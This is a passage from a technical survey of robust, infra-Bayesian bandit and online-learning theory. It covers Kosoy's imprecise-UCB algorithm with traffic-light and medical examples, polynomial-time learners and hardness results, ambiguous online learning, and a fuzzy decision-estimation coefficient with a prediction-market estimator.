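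The natural fix is to add hypotheses such as "the stove always burns, and everything else loses the agent at most c points a round on average", for many values of c, but the average has to be taken over some period. If the period is a fixed number of rounds, an environment in which good and bad runs keep getting longer violates every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to depend on the discount factor γ, but learnability requires the hypotheses to stay the same as γ changes. Otherwise one could include a hypothesis in which the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold, and the agent could test it only by being burned for half its life.

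In the discussion that followed, Kosoy agreed that the bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. She added that a sensible algorithm with such a bound picks a hypothesis that is still plausible and follows the best policy for it, so it has no reason to touch the stove unless that is part of the best policy for some plausible hypothesis. She suggested a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to the policy that is best for the true hypothesis and stays best under a little noise. She then withdrew it, because several hypotheses can be true at once and may have no optimal policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never be certain that this does no good.

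### A bandit with a trapped arm

In Aryal and colleagues' second bandit test, the agent can learn which of two arms is better. One arm gives a point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The agent can recover from this loss, so it isn't a trap in the earlier sense. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior over both. Regret here is the ordinary kind, measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true environment.

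| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents always take the action that currently looks best. Switching the misspecified agent to Thompson sampling hardly helped, giving a median regret of 595.2.

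The regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 rounds. With these values, a pull of the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. So in a risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the trapped arm once, finds out which arm is better, and then avoids the trapped arm. It does the same in a safe world, where its regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 of the 100 rounds on the worse arm, at 0.4 points each.

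With the same figures, a Bayesian who knows which arm is better avoids that arm once she gives the risky world a probability above 4%, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. A Bayesian with an even prior would therefore act much like the infra-Bayesian agent, and would also get less reward in safe worlds. The large difference in the table requires the Bayesian to give a prior probability of 1% to something that happens 99% of the time. The experiment shows that a robust agent is protected against this mistake, and how much reward it loses in exchange. It doesn't show that the protection is worth the lost reward, which depends on how often worlds are risky. The break-even point is again roughly 4%.

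Aryal and colleagues describe their program as a proof of concept. They checked that, when its belief contains a single a-measure, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent. So far it handles only problems without changing states, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. They acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows linearly with time. In the interval bandit, the agent can score 0.3 points a round less than someone who knows the probabilities, however long the game lasts. Its maximin regret there is zero from the first round, because its only hypothesis guarantees no more than 0.4.

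## Bandit algorithms that learn a credal set for each action

In each round of a robust bandit, the agent takes an action x, sees an outcome y that depends partly on nature's choice, and collects the reward r(x, y). Exp3 is enough if there are only a few actions. For problems with infinitely many actions, Kosoy's 2024 thesis describes a large class of hypotheses with which an agent can still achieve low regret. Kosoy and Pathak later asked when a computer can do this in a reasonable time.

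### Traffic lights in a small city

Kosoy's main example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The action is the length of the green and red phases at the two crossings. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting at red lights. If there are no queues and a light is green for g seconds and red for r seconds, a driver meets a red light with probability r/(g + r) and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait over all drivers is r²/(2(g + r)).

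The model has two unknowns, the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined. Residents want a constant amount of leisure, but how they divide it between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights. Each hypothesis assigns values to the two unknowns, and its credal set contains every distribution of traffic with those expected values.

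Suppose the two numbers are 0.05 and 0.8, and each phase must last between 20 and 60 seconds. The table gives the total waiting time under two settings, with the phases as the residents see them.

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Green 40 s and red 20 s at both crossings | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Green 60 s and red 20 s at the beach crossing, green 20 s and red 60 s at the cinema crossing | 3.25 | 19.25 |

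The first setting is the maximin choice. Residents wait equally long on both roads, so it doesn't matter how they divide their trips. The second setting is best if everyone goes to the beach, so an agent that trusted its records after a sunny month might choose it, and residents would then have a very long wait on the first rainy day.

Neither of the usual bandit models fits this problem. A stochastic bandit assumes that each action has a fixed reward distribution, but here the traffic changes from day to day and may depend on earlier settings. An adversarial bandit allows such changes, but with infinitely many actions it needs each day's reward to depend on the action in some regular way, such as linearly. Here, drivers may all switch from the beach to the cinema once a red light lasts longer than 30 seconds, so a tiny change in the action can cause a large change in the reward. Kosoy assumes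 only that the credal set depends on the action in a regular way, but the tradeoff is that the agent must use the less demanding maximin benchmark.

### Equations on the expected outcome

Kosoy requires each credal set to contain exactly the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations. The equations may depend on the action in any continuous way, but the unknown parameters must enter them linearly. In the traffic example, one equation sets the expected traffic on the crossing road equal to the first parameter, and the other sets the expected total of beach and cinema trips equal to the second. Kosoy also assumes that the reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too quickly with it.

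An agent can learn such equations from averages, even though nature picks a new distribution every day. If the expected numbers of beach and cinema trips add up to 0.8 each day, they also add up to 0.8 on average over any run of days. So the agent can estimate the sum from its traffic counts even if it can't forecast either term.

The equations can also fix conditional probabilities, because P(B | A) = p means P(A and B) − p·P(A) = 0. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's drugs every month to control three symptoms. The drug doses and some unknown traits of the patient determine the probability of the first symptom and the probability of the third given the other two. The second symptom depends on the patient's history in a way nobody understands, so the hypotheses leave its probability open.

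The agent has to observe outcomes as well as rewards, because otherwise the framework would cover almost nothing new. If the only observation is a single number, a linear equation either fixes its expected value, which gives an ordinary stochastic bandit, or doesn't restrict it at all, which leaves nothing to learn. Kosoy's assumptions exclude hypotheses such as "the reward is at least 0.7 on average", because they are inequalities. An agent that sees only rewards can partly get around this limitation by recording the square and higher powers of each reward as further parts of the outcome, and using hypotheses that link their averages.

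Inequalities can make learning very slow when there is a continuous range of actions, although they did not for the agent with two buttons. Suppose an action is a unit vector x in D dimensions, an outcome is a point y in the unit ball, and the reward is their inner product, x·y. Each hypothesis is specified by a unit vector u and allows every outcome distribution under which the mean of u·y is at most 1/2. The best action under that hypothesis is −u, which guarantees an expected reward of at least −1/2.

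If the agent plays some other x, nature can respond with the outcome −(1/2 + δ)x, which gives a reward of −1/2 − δ. The hypothesis allows this response unless x is within an angle of about 2√δ of −u. Each loss of δ therefore rules out only a small patch of the sphere, and covering the sphere takes on the order of δ^(−(D−1)/2) patches. Nature can keep this up for T rounds if δ is about T^(−2/(D−1)), so the regret is of order

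T · T^(−2/(D−1)) = T^((D−3)/(D−1))

The exponent is 1/3 in four dimensions and 0.9 in 21. Kosoy proves a lower bound with this exponent for a family of equations that converges to these inequalities. She also reports that her early attempts with inequalities on the reward often met the same obstacle.

### Optimism about the hypothesis, pessimism inside it

The standard algorithm for stochastic bandits, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried. The total is an optimistic estimate of how good the action is, and by taking the action, the agent either benefits from a good action or soon learns that the estimate was too high.

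Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB or IUCB, applies the same kind of optimism to hypotheses:

1. The agent keeps a confidence set of the hypotheses that it has not ruled out. At first it contains the whole class.
2. For each hypothesis in the set, the agent works out the highest reward that any action guarantees. It selects the hypothesis with the best guarantee and takes the action that provides it.
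3. It repeats this action and averages the outcomes until the average is far enough from what some of the remaining hypotheses allow.
4. It then removes the hypotheses that disagree with the average by more than chance would explain, and returns to step 2.

In the traffic example, IUCB starts with the hypothesis that nobody drives, since the waiting time would then be zero. The first few traffic counts rule this out, and the agent moves on to the lightest traffic still compatible with its counts.

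The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, because it can correct a mistake about that, but pessimistic about what nature will choose from the credal set, because it can't learn that from any amount of experience.

As long as the true hypothesis stays in the confidence set, the optimistic hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. If the average outcome is consistent with the optimistic hypothesis, the agent's average reward is at least this guarantee, so the agent has no regret. If the average outcome is inconsistent with it, the agent can cut the confidence set. Each cut makes the set substantially narrower in some direction, so after a limited number of cuts it is too thin for the remaining errors to add much regret. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of cuts is at most of order D_Z², where D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains the unknown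 parameters.

For a suitable setting of the algorithm, Kosoy proves that the regret after T rounds is at most of order

R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T + C · D_Z²

again up to logarithmic factors. Here D_W is the number of independent equations and C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The number of actions doesn't appear, because IUCB only ever takes actions that are optimal under some hypothesis.

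The parameter S, called the sine, describes the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the equation's solutions form a straight line across it. A line through the centre meets the edge at a right angle, so S is 1. A line 0.99 from the centre meets the edge at a shallow angle, and S is only about 0.14. When S is small, a small error in the equation can cause a large error in the estimated worst case. For example, a line that just touches the disc allows only one expected outcome, but moving it inwards by 0.01 creates a chord 0.28 long, and nature could pick any point on that chord as the expected outcome.

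The parameter R is the size of the largest parameter vector, measured by how strongly it can affect the equations. It can be large if the equations are much more sensitive to some parameters than to others, since the agent then has trouble estimating the parameters with weak effects. R and S are harmless in many natural cases. For the patient with three symptoms, S is 1 and R is at most 12.

Stochastic linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a linear function of the action, are a special case of this setting. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had already proved a lower bound of order D√T for them, where D is the dimension, so any regret bound here must also grow at least as fast as √T. Kosoy also constructed problems showing that the bound must depend on R and S. If the regret is some factor times √T, that factor must grow at least as fast as R^(1/3) and faster than (1/S)^a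 for any a below 1/2. These lower bounds are still well below her upper bound, and she left open whether the bound must depend on D_W. For stochastic linear bandits, her upper bound is of order D²√T, while the best algorithms achieve D√T. Appel and Kosoy improved the dependence on dimension in 2025.

### Logarithmic regret when there is a gap

In an ordinary bandit, regret can grow much more slowly than √T if the best action is clearly better than the next best. For K actions with rewards between −1 and 1, and a gap of g between the two highest expected rewards, UCB's regret is at most (16K ln T)/g + 3K.

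Kosoy proves a similar result for IUCB, but the gap has to take nature's choices into account. It is sufficient that, under each hypothesis, the highest expected reward nature could allow any suboptimal action is at least g below the lowest expected reward of the optimal one. If the optimal action guarantees an expected reward of 0.6 and the others can never average more than 0.5, the gap is at least 0.1. But if another action could average 0.7, the condition would fail, because nature could make that action look better than the optimal one indefinitely.

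More generally, the agent needs to be able to detect a hypothesis that misleads it. Suppose a false hypothesis promises at least as much as the true one but recommends an inferior action. The gap is the smallest distance, over all such cases, between the expected outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that action. If g is positive, nature can't satisfy both hypotheses at once, so the agent will discover its mistake after a limited number of rounds. The regret is then at most of order

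R² · S⁻² · D_W^(5/3) · D_Z⁴ · (ln T)/g + C · D_Z²

For small problems, the factor multiplying the logarithm matters more than the logarithm's slow growth. Kosoy applies the result to a repeated zero-sum game in which the agent doesn't know the payoffs. If the possible payoff tables have a gap of g, the regret is of order ln T, multiplied by the number of entries in the table to the power 17/3 and divided by g. With two moves for each player and g = 0.1, that factor is about 26,000. If we ignore the constants hidden in both bounds, this bound becomes smaller than Exp3's √(T K ln K) only after more than 300 billion rounds. The result shows that learning can be fast in principle, but it doesn't give a practical reason to prefer IUCB in such a game.

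### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy's analysis left out computing time. In step 2 of IUCB, the agent has to search all the remaining hypotheses and actions and find a worst case for each pair, and she gave no efficient way to do this.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented an efficient learner for a special case. They call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α above zero. Requiring only that the average regret tend to zero would not be enough, because a slow learner could meet that requirement by postponing its long calculations until T was so large that they took little time in comparison.

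In their special case, the actions form a ball, the outcomes form another ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of equations

Cy + Bx + d = 0

for the expected outcome y of action x, where the agent doesn't know the coefficients C, B and d. The sine must also stay above a fixed minimum for every hypothesis and action. The traffic example doesn't qualify, because its actions and outcomes form boxes instead of balls and its reward isn't linear in the lengths of the phases.

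The learner combines the action x and the outcome y into one vector, w = (1, x, y). For every action and every expected outcome that the true hypothesis allows, this vector lies in a subspace L. If outcomes had no noise, any outcome that didn't fit what the learner knew would reveal a new direction in L. This could happen at most q times, where q is the number of coordinates of w.

With noise, no single outcome proves that a direction belongs to L. The agent therefore keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that roughly match the outcomes it has seen so far,

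{ w : wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1 }

where V is a matrix that the agent updates. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball of radius 1/√n, and the agent stretches it towards what it observes. The agent divides the T rounds into blocks of n rounds and does the following in each block:

1. It looks for an action for which the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome. If there is one, the agent chooses it to learn more about it.
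2. Otherwise, it works out the worst reward for each action among the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and chooses the action for which this is highest.
3. It takes the chosen action n times and averages the outcomes. Let w̄ be the vector that combines the action with this average.
4. If w̄ lies outside the ellipsoid, the agent adds w̄w̄ᵀ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w̄. Otherwise it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

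This learner is optimistic in a different way from IUCB. It assumes that nature can do only the kinds of things it has already done, so it may underestimate how bad the worst case is.

A block is informative if it leads the agent to stretch the ellipsoid. There can't be many informative blocks, because each one more than doubles the determinant of V, by the formula

det(V + w̄w̄ᵀ) = det(V) · (1 + w̄ᵀV⁻¹w̄)

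where the last term is above 1 whenever w̄ lies outside the ellipsoid. The determinant can't keep doubling for long, because w̄ has a bounded length and each update can therefore add only so much to V. Kosoy and Pathak show that there are at most about q(4 + 2 log₂ n) informative blocks. If the action and the outcome are single numbers, q is 3. With a billion rounds in blocks of a million, at most 132 of the 1,000 blocks can then be informative.

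In an uninformative block, the average outcome was one that the agent had already considered possible, so its average reward was at least as high as the worst case it had calculated. This worst case is at most about 1/√n below the true maximin value, because averaging n outcomes leaves noise of that size. The regret is therefore about √n per block, or T/√n over all T/n blocks. An informative block may cost as much as n, but there are only about log n of these. Ignoring logarithms, the total is

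n + T/√n

Longer blocks reduce the noise but increase the regret from each informative block. The two terms balance at n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds and each term is 10,000.

Choosing the action is the hardest calculation, because the agent must maximise a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the minimum into a maximum, leaving a single maximisation. This problem is non-convex, but it has only nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 that a computer can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed.

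### A penalty and an early stopping rule

This learner finishes every block, even if the first few outcomes are already far outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner can stop early. It measures how unfamiliar an outcome is by

p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w

which equals 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid, and it chooses the action with the highest score

U(x) = min { r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) : y any possible outcome }

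The worst case now covers all outcomes, not just those in the ellipsoid. The penalty λ · p makes unfamiliar outcomes count for less, so an outcome unlike any the agent has seen affects the score only if it is very bad.

The score gives the agent a running limit on its regret. Let V* be the best guarantee under the true hypothesis and ȳ the average outcome after n rounds of a block. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret in the block so far satisfies

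n · (V* − r(x, ȳ)) ≤ λ · n · p(x, ȳ) + n/λ

The agent can calculate n · p(x, ȳ) after every round, and it ends the block as soon as the product reaches 1. The block lasts about four rounds if p stays near 0.25 and about 10,000 if p stays near 0.0001. When the agent updates V after the block, it multiplies w̄w̄ᵀ by the block's length, since averages over more rounds contain less noise.

The stopping rule keeps the first term below 4λ in every block. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant, so there are only about log T blocks. The second term adds about 1/λ for each round. The total regret is therefore about

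λ log T + T/λ

which is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when λ is about √T. For a million rounds, this reduces the regret from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,000. The agent doesn't need to know the sine to run the algorithm, although the regret bound grows with its inverse square.

No learner can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors, because this special case still includes stochastic linear bandits. Let the outcome be the reward, and let the equation be y = θ·x for an unknown vector θ. The hypothesis then fixes the expected reward of every action, so the maximin benchmark is the same as the ordinary one and the known lower bound applies. Kosoy's logarithmic bound doesn't contradict this, because it depends on a gap between the best action and the next best. These linear bandits have no such gap, since a ball has a smooth edge and there are always other actions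 arbitrarily close to the best one.

Kosoy and Pathak state that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T after they gave it their notes from a few months of work. They proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with GPT models helping to find relevant literature. AI models also drafted the appendix with the full proofs from Kosoy and Pathak's notes and revised it over many rounds of feedback.

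### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small changes to this special case make efficient learning impossible, unless some problems generally believed to have no efficient algorithms do have them. Most of their proofs concern planning, which means finding the best action when the true hypothesis is known. We could use an efficient learner for planning by running it against a simulated nature that always picks a nearly worst outcome. If the learner's regret is low, the action it took in a randomly chosen round is probably close to optimal. So if planning is hard, learning is hard too, provided that the worst outcomes are easy to compute.

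The first change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Planning then becomes as hard as MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In the proof, the reward that an action guarantees is proportional to a sum of absolute values, one for each vertex. Maximising the sum requires choosing a sign for each vertex, which amounts to assigning the vertex to one of the two groups.

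This is the most troubling of the hardness results for applications, because a simplex is the natural way to represent an outcome with finitely many possible values, such as which of three symptoms a patient has. However, the result concerns the worst case as the number of possible outcomes grows, so it does not rule out fast algorithms for small or typical problems.

The shape of the action set also affects how hard planning is. If the actions form a simplex, the agent only needs to consider its corners and can run Exp3 on them. But a polytope can have far more corners than faces. An n-dimensional cube has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners, and each corner can represent one way of dividing the n vertices of a graph into two groups. Planning over a cube of actions is therefore also as hard as MAX-CUT, even if the outcomes form a ball.

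Another change keeps both balls but lets the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the action. This makes the equations trilinear, meaning linear separately in the action, the parameters and the outcome. Kosoy's thesis allows such equations, so her regret bound covers problems that probably have no efficient learner. The hardness proof uses the problem of finding a clique, a group of vertices all joined to one another. In this construction, each action has only one possible expected outcome, so nature has no influence on the expected reward, and planning is hard only because the reward is a complicated function of the action.

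Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. Kosoy and Pathak's last construction can be described using n guests at a party. An action chooses k of the guests, and the reward is the fraction of pairs among them who are friends. The hypothesis specifies k guests who are all friends with one another, and nature may choose which other pairs are friends. Planning is trivial because the best action is to choose the k guests the hypothesis specifies.

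Now suppose nature shows the agent the same complete list of friendships in every round. The list is consistent with every group of k mutual friends, so the agent can't tell which one the true hypothesis specifies, but any of them earns the full reward. After one round, the agent has all the data it needs to find such a group, but finding a clique in an arbitrary graph is computationally hard.

Kosoy and Pathak conclude that their linear case appears to lie at the boundary of what is tractable. They show that several natural ways of extending it fail. Other classes of hypotheses may still allow efficient learning, but they leave finding them as an open problem.

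### Predicting more than one label

Set-valued hypotheses are also useful for prediction without actions. In online learning, a learner predicts a label in each round, such as tomorrow's weather, and theorists count its mistakes. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a version in which the learner may predict several labels in a round. Each hypothesis also allows several labels, and the learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. A prediction is correct if it includes the right label and doesn't include any label that the true hypothesis rules out.

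The second condition prevents the learner from always predicting the set of all labels. Suppose the true hypothesis allows sun or rain tomorrow but not snow, and it rains. "Rain" and "sun or rain" are both correct predictions, but "sun, rain or snow" is a mistake. The learner therefore has to find out which labels are possible, but doesn't have to work out which of them will occur.

Kosoy proves that, for every class of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over T rounds is constant, of order √T, or of order T, up to logarithmic factors. Classes in the last group are essentially unlearnable. She suggests applications to recommendation algorithms, lossless compression and dynamical systems that can develop in several ways from the same state. She also finds a close connection with "apple tasting", a problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good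 only by tasting it.

Kosoy and Pathak point to a closer parallel with robust bandits in 2026 work by Alireza Pour, Farnam Mansouri and Shai Ben-David. Each hypothesis there also gives a set of labels, but the learner only has to guess one of them. The benchmark, like the maximin one, is a learner that knows the true hypothesis but not which of the permitted labels the adversary will pick. Ambiguous online learning requires the learner to know more, because it makes a mistake every time it names a label that the true hypothesis excludes. A robust bandit agent can stay wrong about what nature may do as long as it keeps earning the guaranteed reward.

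## General regret bounds and robust Markov decision processes

Kosoy's bandit algorithms work for hypotheses that take the form of linear equations. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for set-valued hypotheses of any form, including those about episodes with many steps. They do this by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced for single-valued hypotheses in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021).

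### The decision-estimation coefficient

Suppose the left button lights its lamp half the time, the right button lights its lamp either 70% or 30% of the time, and the agent currently estimates 30%. Pressing right earns an average of 0.2 points less than pressing left if the estimate is correct and 0.2 points more if it is wrong, but an agent that never presses right will never find out which. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret per round an agent has to risk in such a position.

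The coefficient needs a measure of how easily data can separate two hypotheses. For distributions P and Q over observations, the squared Hellinger distance is

D²(P, Q) = 1 − Σₒ √( P(o) Q(o) )

It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/D² observations. For lamps that light 30% and 70% of the time, D² is about 0.083, so a dozen presses provide useful evidence.

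Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate, p a distribution from which it might draw its action, and ε a small positive number. With the earlier notation, in which f_M(a) is the reward of action a under hypothesis M and V_M is the highest such reward, the version of the coefficient in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) is

dec(ε, M̄) = min over p of max { V_M − E_p[f_M(a)] : M ∈ H, E_p[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε² }

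The maximum is taken only over hypotheses that the agent's data would barely distinguish from M̄ if it chose its actions using p. The agent can reduce the coefficient by choosing actions that do well under these hypotheses or actions that reveal the differences between them.

With the two buttons and ε = 0.01, an agent that always presses left gets no evidence about the right button, so the 70% hypothesis stays in the comparison and the regret is 0.2. If the agent presses right just over 0.12% of the time, the expected squared distance exceeds 0.0001 and only the 30% hypothesis remains, against which the regret is about 0.2 × 0.0012 = 0.00024.

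An agent may have to give up much more reward to get information. Suppose one of two buttons is slightly better, but neither has a lamp, and the agent can compare them only by opening the machine, which loses it a point. If it opens the machine with probability q, it loses an average of q points per round and can still miss a difference between the buttons of up to about ε/√q. These two losses balance when q is about ε^(2/3), so the coefficient is also of this order. Over T rounds, an agent can typically bring ε down to about 1/√T, which gives a total regret of about T · T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3).

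*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the coefficient gives a lower limit on the regret of any algorithm, and that the distribution p that attains the minimum determines how much an algorithm should explore. The 2021 paper uses this distribution in an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions (E2D), which turns any method for estimating the environment into a method for choosing actions. For single-valued hypotheses, E2D's regret matches the lower limit up to a factor that depends on the quality of the estimates.

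### Three changes for sets

Appel and Kosoy first replace the distance. Suppose the estimate is that the right button lights its lamp 80% of the time, and a hypothesis says "at least 70%". Data from an 80% lamp can't count against this hypothesis, so the distance between them should be zero. But a lamp that lights every time also satisfies the hypothesis and is far from the estimate, so the distance in the other direction should be positive. They define the distance from a credal set Ψ to a credal set Φ as

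D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ ∈ Ψ of min over ν ∈ Φ of D(μ, ν)

This is small when Ψ is almost a subset of Φ. In the example, the squared distance is 0 from the estimate to the hypothesis and about 0.11 from the hypothesis to the estimate.

They also calculate regret differently. The agent's reward depends on what nature does, and it may be higher than the worst case the true hypothesis allows. So they compare the hypothesis's guarantee V_M with the reward f_M̄(a) that the estimate predicts, rather than with the worst-case reward f_M(a).

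The last change softens the cutoff. The formula above puts no limit on the regret against a hypothesis whose distance from the estimate is slightly too large, and Appel and Kosoy could not extend the classical proof to sets with this cutoff. They instead let the maximum range over weightings μ of the hypotheses, where the weights may add up to less than one:

dec_fuzzy(ε, M̄) = min over p of max over μ of { E_{μ,p}[V_M − f_M̄(a)] : E_{μ,p}[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε² }

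A hypothesis at an expected squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of one half. Half the regret against it is then at most the coefficient, so the regret is at most twice the coefficient. The bound weakens as the distance grows but never disappears.

The softer cutoff can make the coefficient much larger. Take the hypotheses "the right lamp lights at least 70% of the time" and "the right lamp may do anything", with an estimate of 30%. With ε = 0.01, the strict cutoff would again give 0.00024. In the fuzzy version, an agent that presses right with probability q faces a value of

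0.2q + 0.2ε²/(0.083q)

where the second term comes from the small weight that μ can still put on the first hypothesis. The best q is about 0.035, and the coefficient is about 0.014, nearly sixty times larger. It shrinks in proportion to ε, whereas the strict version shrinks in proportion to ε².

Appel and Kosoy give an equivalent form that helps explain this choice. They take the regret against each hypothesis and subtract γ times the expected squared distance, where γ is an exchange rate between information and regret. The agent minimises the largest result, which counts as zero if it is negative. Adding γε² and choosing the best γ gives the fuzzy coefficient. In the example, γ is about 69, so evidence that adds 0.01 to the squared distance offsets about 0.7 points of regret.

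### Accurate but too optimistic

When hypotheses are single-valued, an estimate that is close to the truth also predicts the reward well, but this can fail when they are sets. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm actually gives 0.8, and the estimate keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction satisfies the hypothesis, so its one-way distance is zero in every round even though it is 0.1 too high.

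Such an error can reduce the agent's reward. If another arm reliably gives 0.85, an agent that relies on the estimate keeps choosing the 0.8 arm and loses 0.05 points a round. A regret bound therefore requires that both the estimator's total squared distance from every true hypothesis and its total overestimate of the reward be small.

Averaging past outcomes does not ensure the second property. Suppose an arm gives one point in each of the first 5,000 rounds and nothing in the next 5,000. The running average is correct in the first half but falls slowly in the second, reaching one half in the last round. Its predictions for the second half total about 3,470 points, none of which the agent receives. For T rounds of this kind, the overestimate is about 0.35T, so it never becomes negligible relative to T.

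### A prediction market as an estimator

Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, and a further "pessimistic" bettor always bets that the reward will be lower than the forecast. In each round:

1. The market sets a forecast M̂(a) for each action a. It chooses the distribution that minimises a sum over the bettors, weighted by their wealth. A hypothesis M contributes 2D²(M̂(a) → M(a)), and the pessimist contributes η times the expected reward, where η is about √(ln 2 / T).
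2. The agent takes an action a and observes o.
3. The market multiplies the wealth of M's bettor by √( μ(o) / M̂(a)(o) ) + D²(M̂(a) → M(a)), where μ is the distribution in M(a) closest to the forecast. It multiplies the pessimist's wealth by 1 + η × (expected reward − actual reward).

A bettor whose hypothesis allows the forecast makes no bet, because μ then equals the forecast and the factor is 1. The bettor whose hypothesis is "anything may happen" therefore never gains or loses.

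If two bettors start with equal wealth and their hypotheses are "at least 70%" and "at most 40%", the market forecasts a 55% chance that the lamp will light. Leaving out the pessimist, one round changes their wealth as follows:

| | "At least 70%" | "At most 40%" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| If the lamp lights | 0.569 | 0.431 | 1 |
| If the lamp stays dark | 0.415 | 0.585 | 1 |

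The market chooses the forecast that minimizes the sum in step 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another doesn't change the sum, and this implies that the bettors' total wealth after the round is the same for either outcome. Every bet is also fair at the forecast, because if the outcome came from M̂(a), the square root would average 1 − D², and adding D² brings the average factor to 1. The total wealth would therefore equal its starting value on average, and since it doesn't depend on the outcome, it must always equal that value.

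No bettor can therefore end up with more than all the wealth. But a true hypothesis's bettor tends to profit whenever the forecast lies outside its credal set. Because this set is convex and μ is its closest member to the forecast, the reciprocal of the bettor's factor averages at most 1 − D², whichever member of the set nature uses. This is at most e^(−D²), so large total errors would make the bettor's wealth grow exponentially, except with small probability. The bettor starts with 1/(2|H|) of the wealth, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, and can't finish with more than 1. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances over all rounds add up to at most

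β = ln( 2|H| / δ )

For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is ln(200,000), or about 12.2, regardless of the number of rounds. A million hypotheses would raise it only to about 19.1. Appel and Kosoy note that Bayesian updating has a similar bound in the classical case.

The pessimist deals with the 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 example. The bettor for the true hypothesis doesn't object to a forecast of 0.9, but the pessimist gains from it on average and, as its wealth grows, pulls the forecast down. It starts with almost half the wealth, so it can only about double it, which limits the total overestimate to roughly

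(ln 2)/η + ηT = 2√(T ln 2)

Appel and Kosoy add an allowance for chance and obtain a bound, α, of √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 470 points. A third kind of bettor, which always predicts a uniform distribution, prevents division by zero and needs only a very small share of the wealth.

To handle an infinite class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy choose a finite list such that every hypothesis in the class is close to one on the list. They then widen each listed hypothesis to include every distribution within a small distance of its sets. If some hypothesis in the class is true, the widened version of the listed hypothesis close to it is also true, so the market can run with one bettor per listed hypothesis. This works because the widened version is still a set-valued hypothesis, which a class of single environments could not include.

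### The regret theorem

The robust version of E2D combines these parts. In each round it gets a forecast from the estimator, finds the distribution p that minimises the fuzzy coefficient over the remaining hypotheses, draws an action from p, and rules out any hypothesis whose total squared distance from the forecasts exceeds β. Let dec_fuzzy(ε) be the coefficient for the least favourable estimate, and set ε = √(β/T). Appel and Kosoy prove that for every hypothesis in the class, the maximin regret is at most

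2T · dec_fuzzy(ε) + α + 2Tδ

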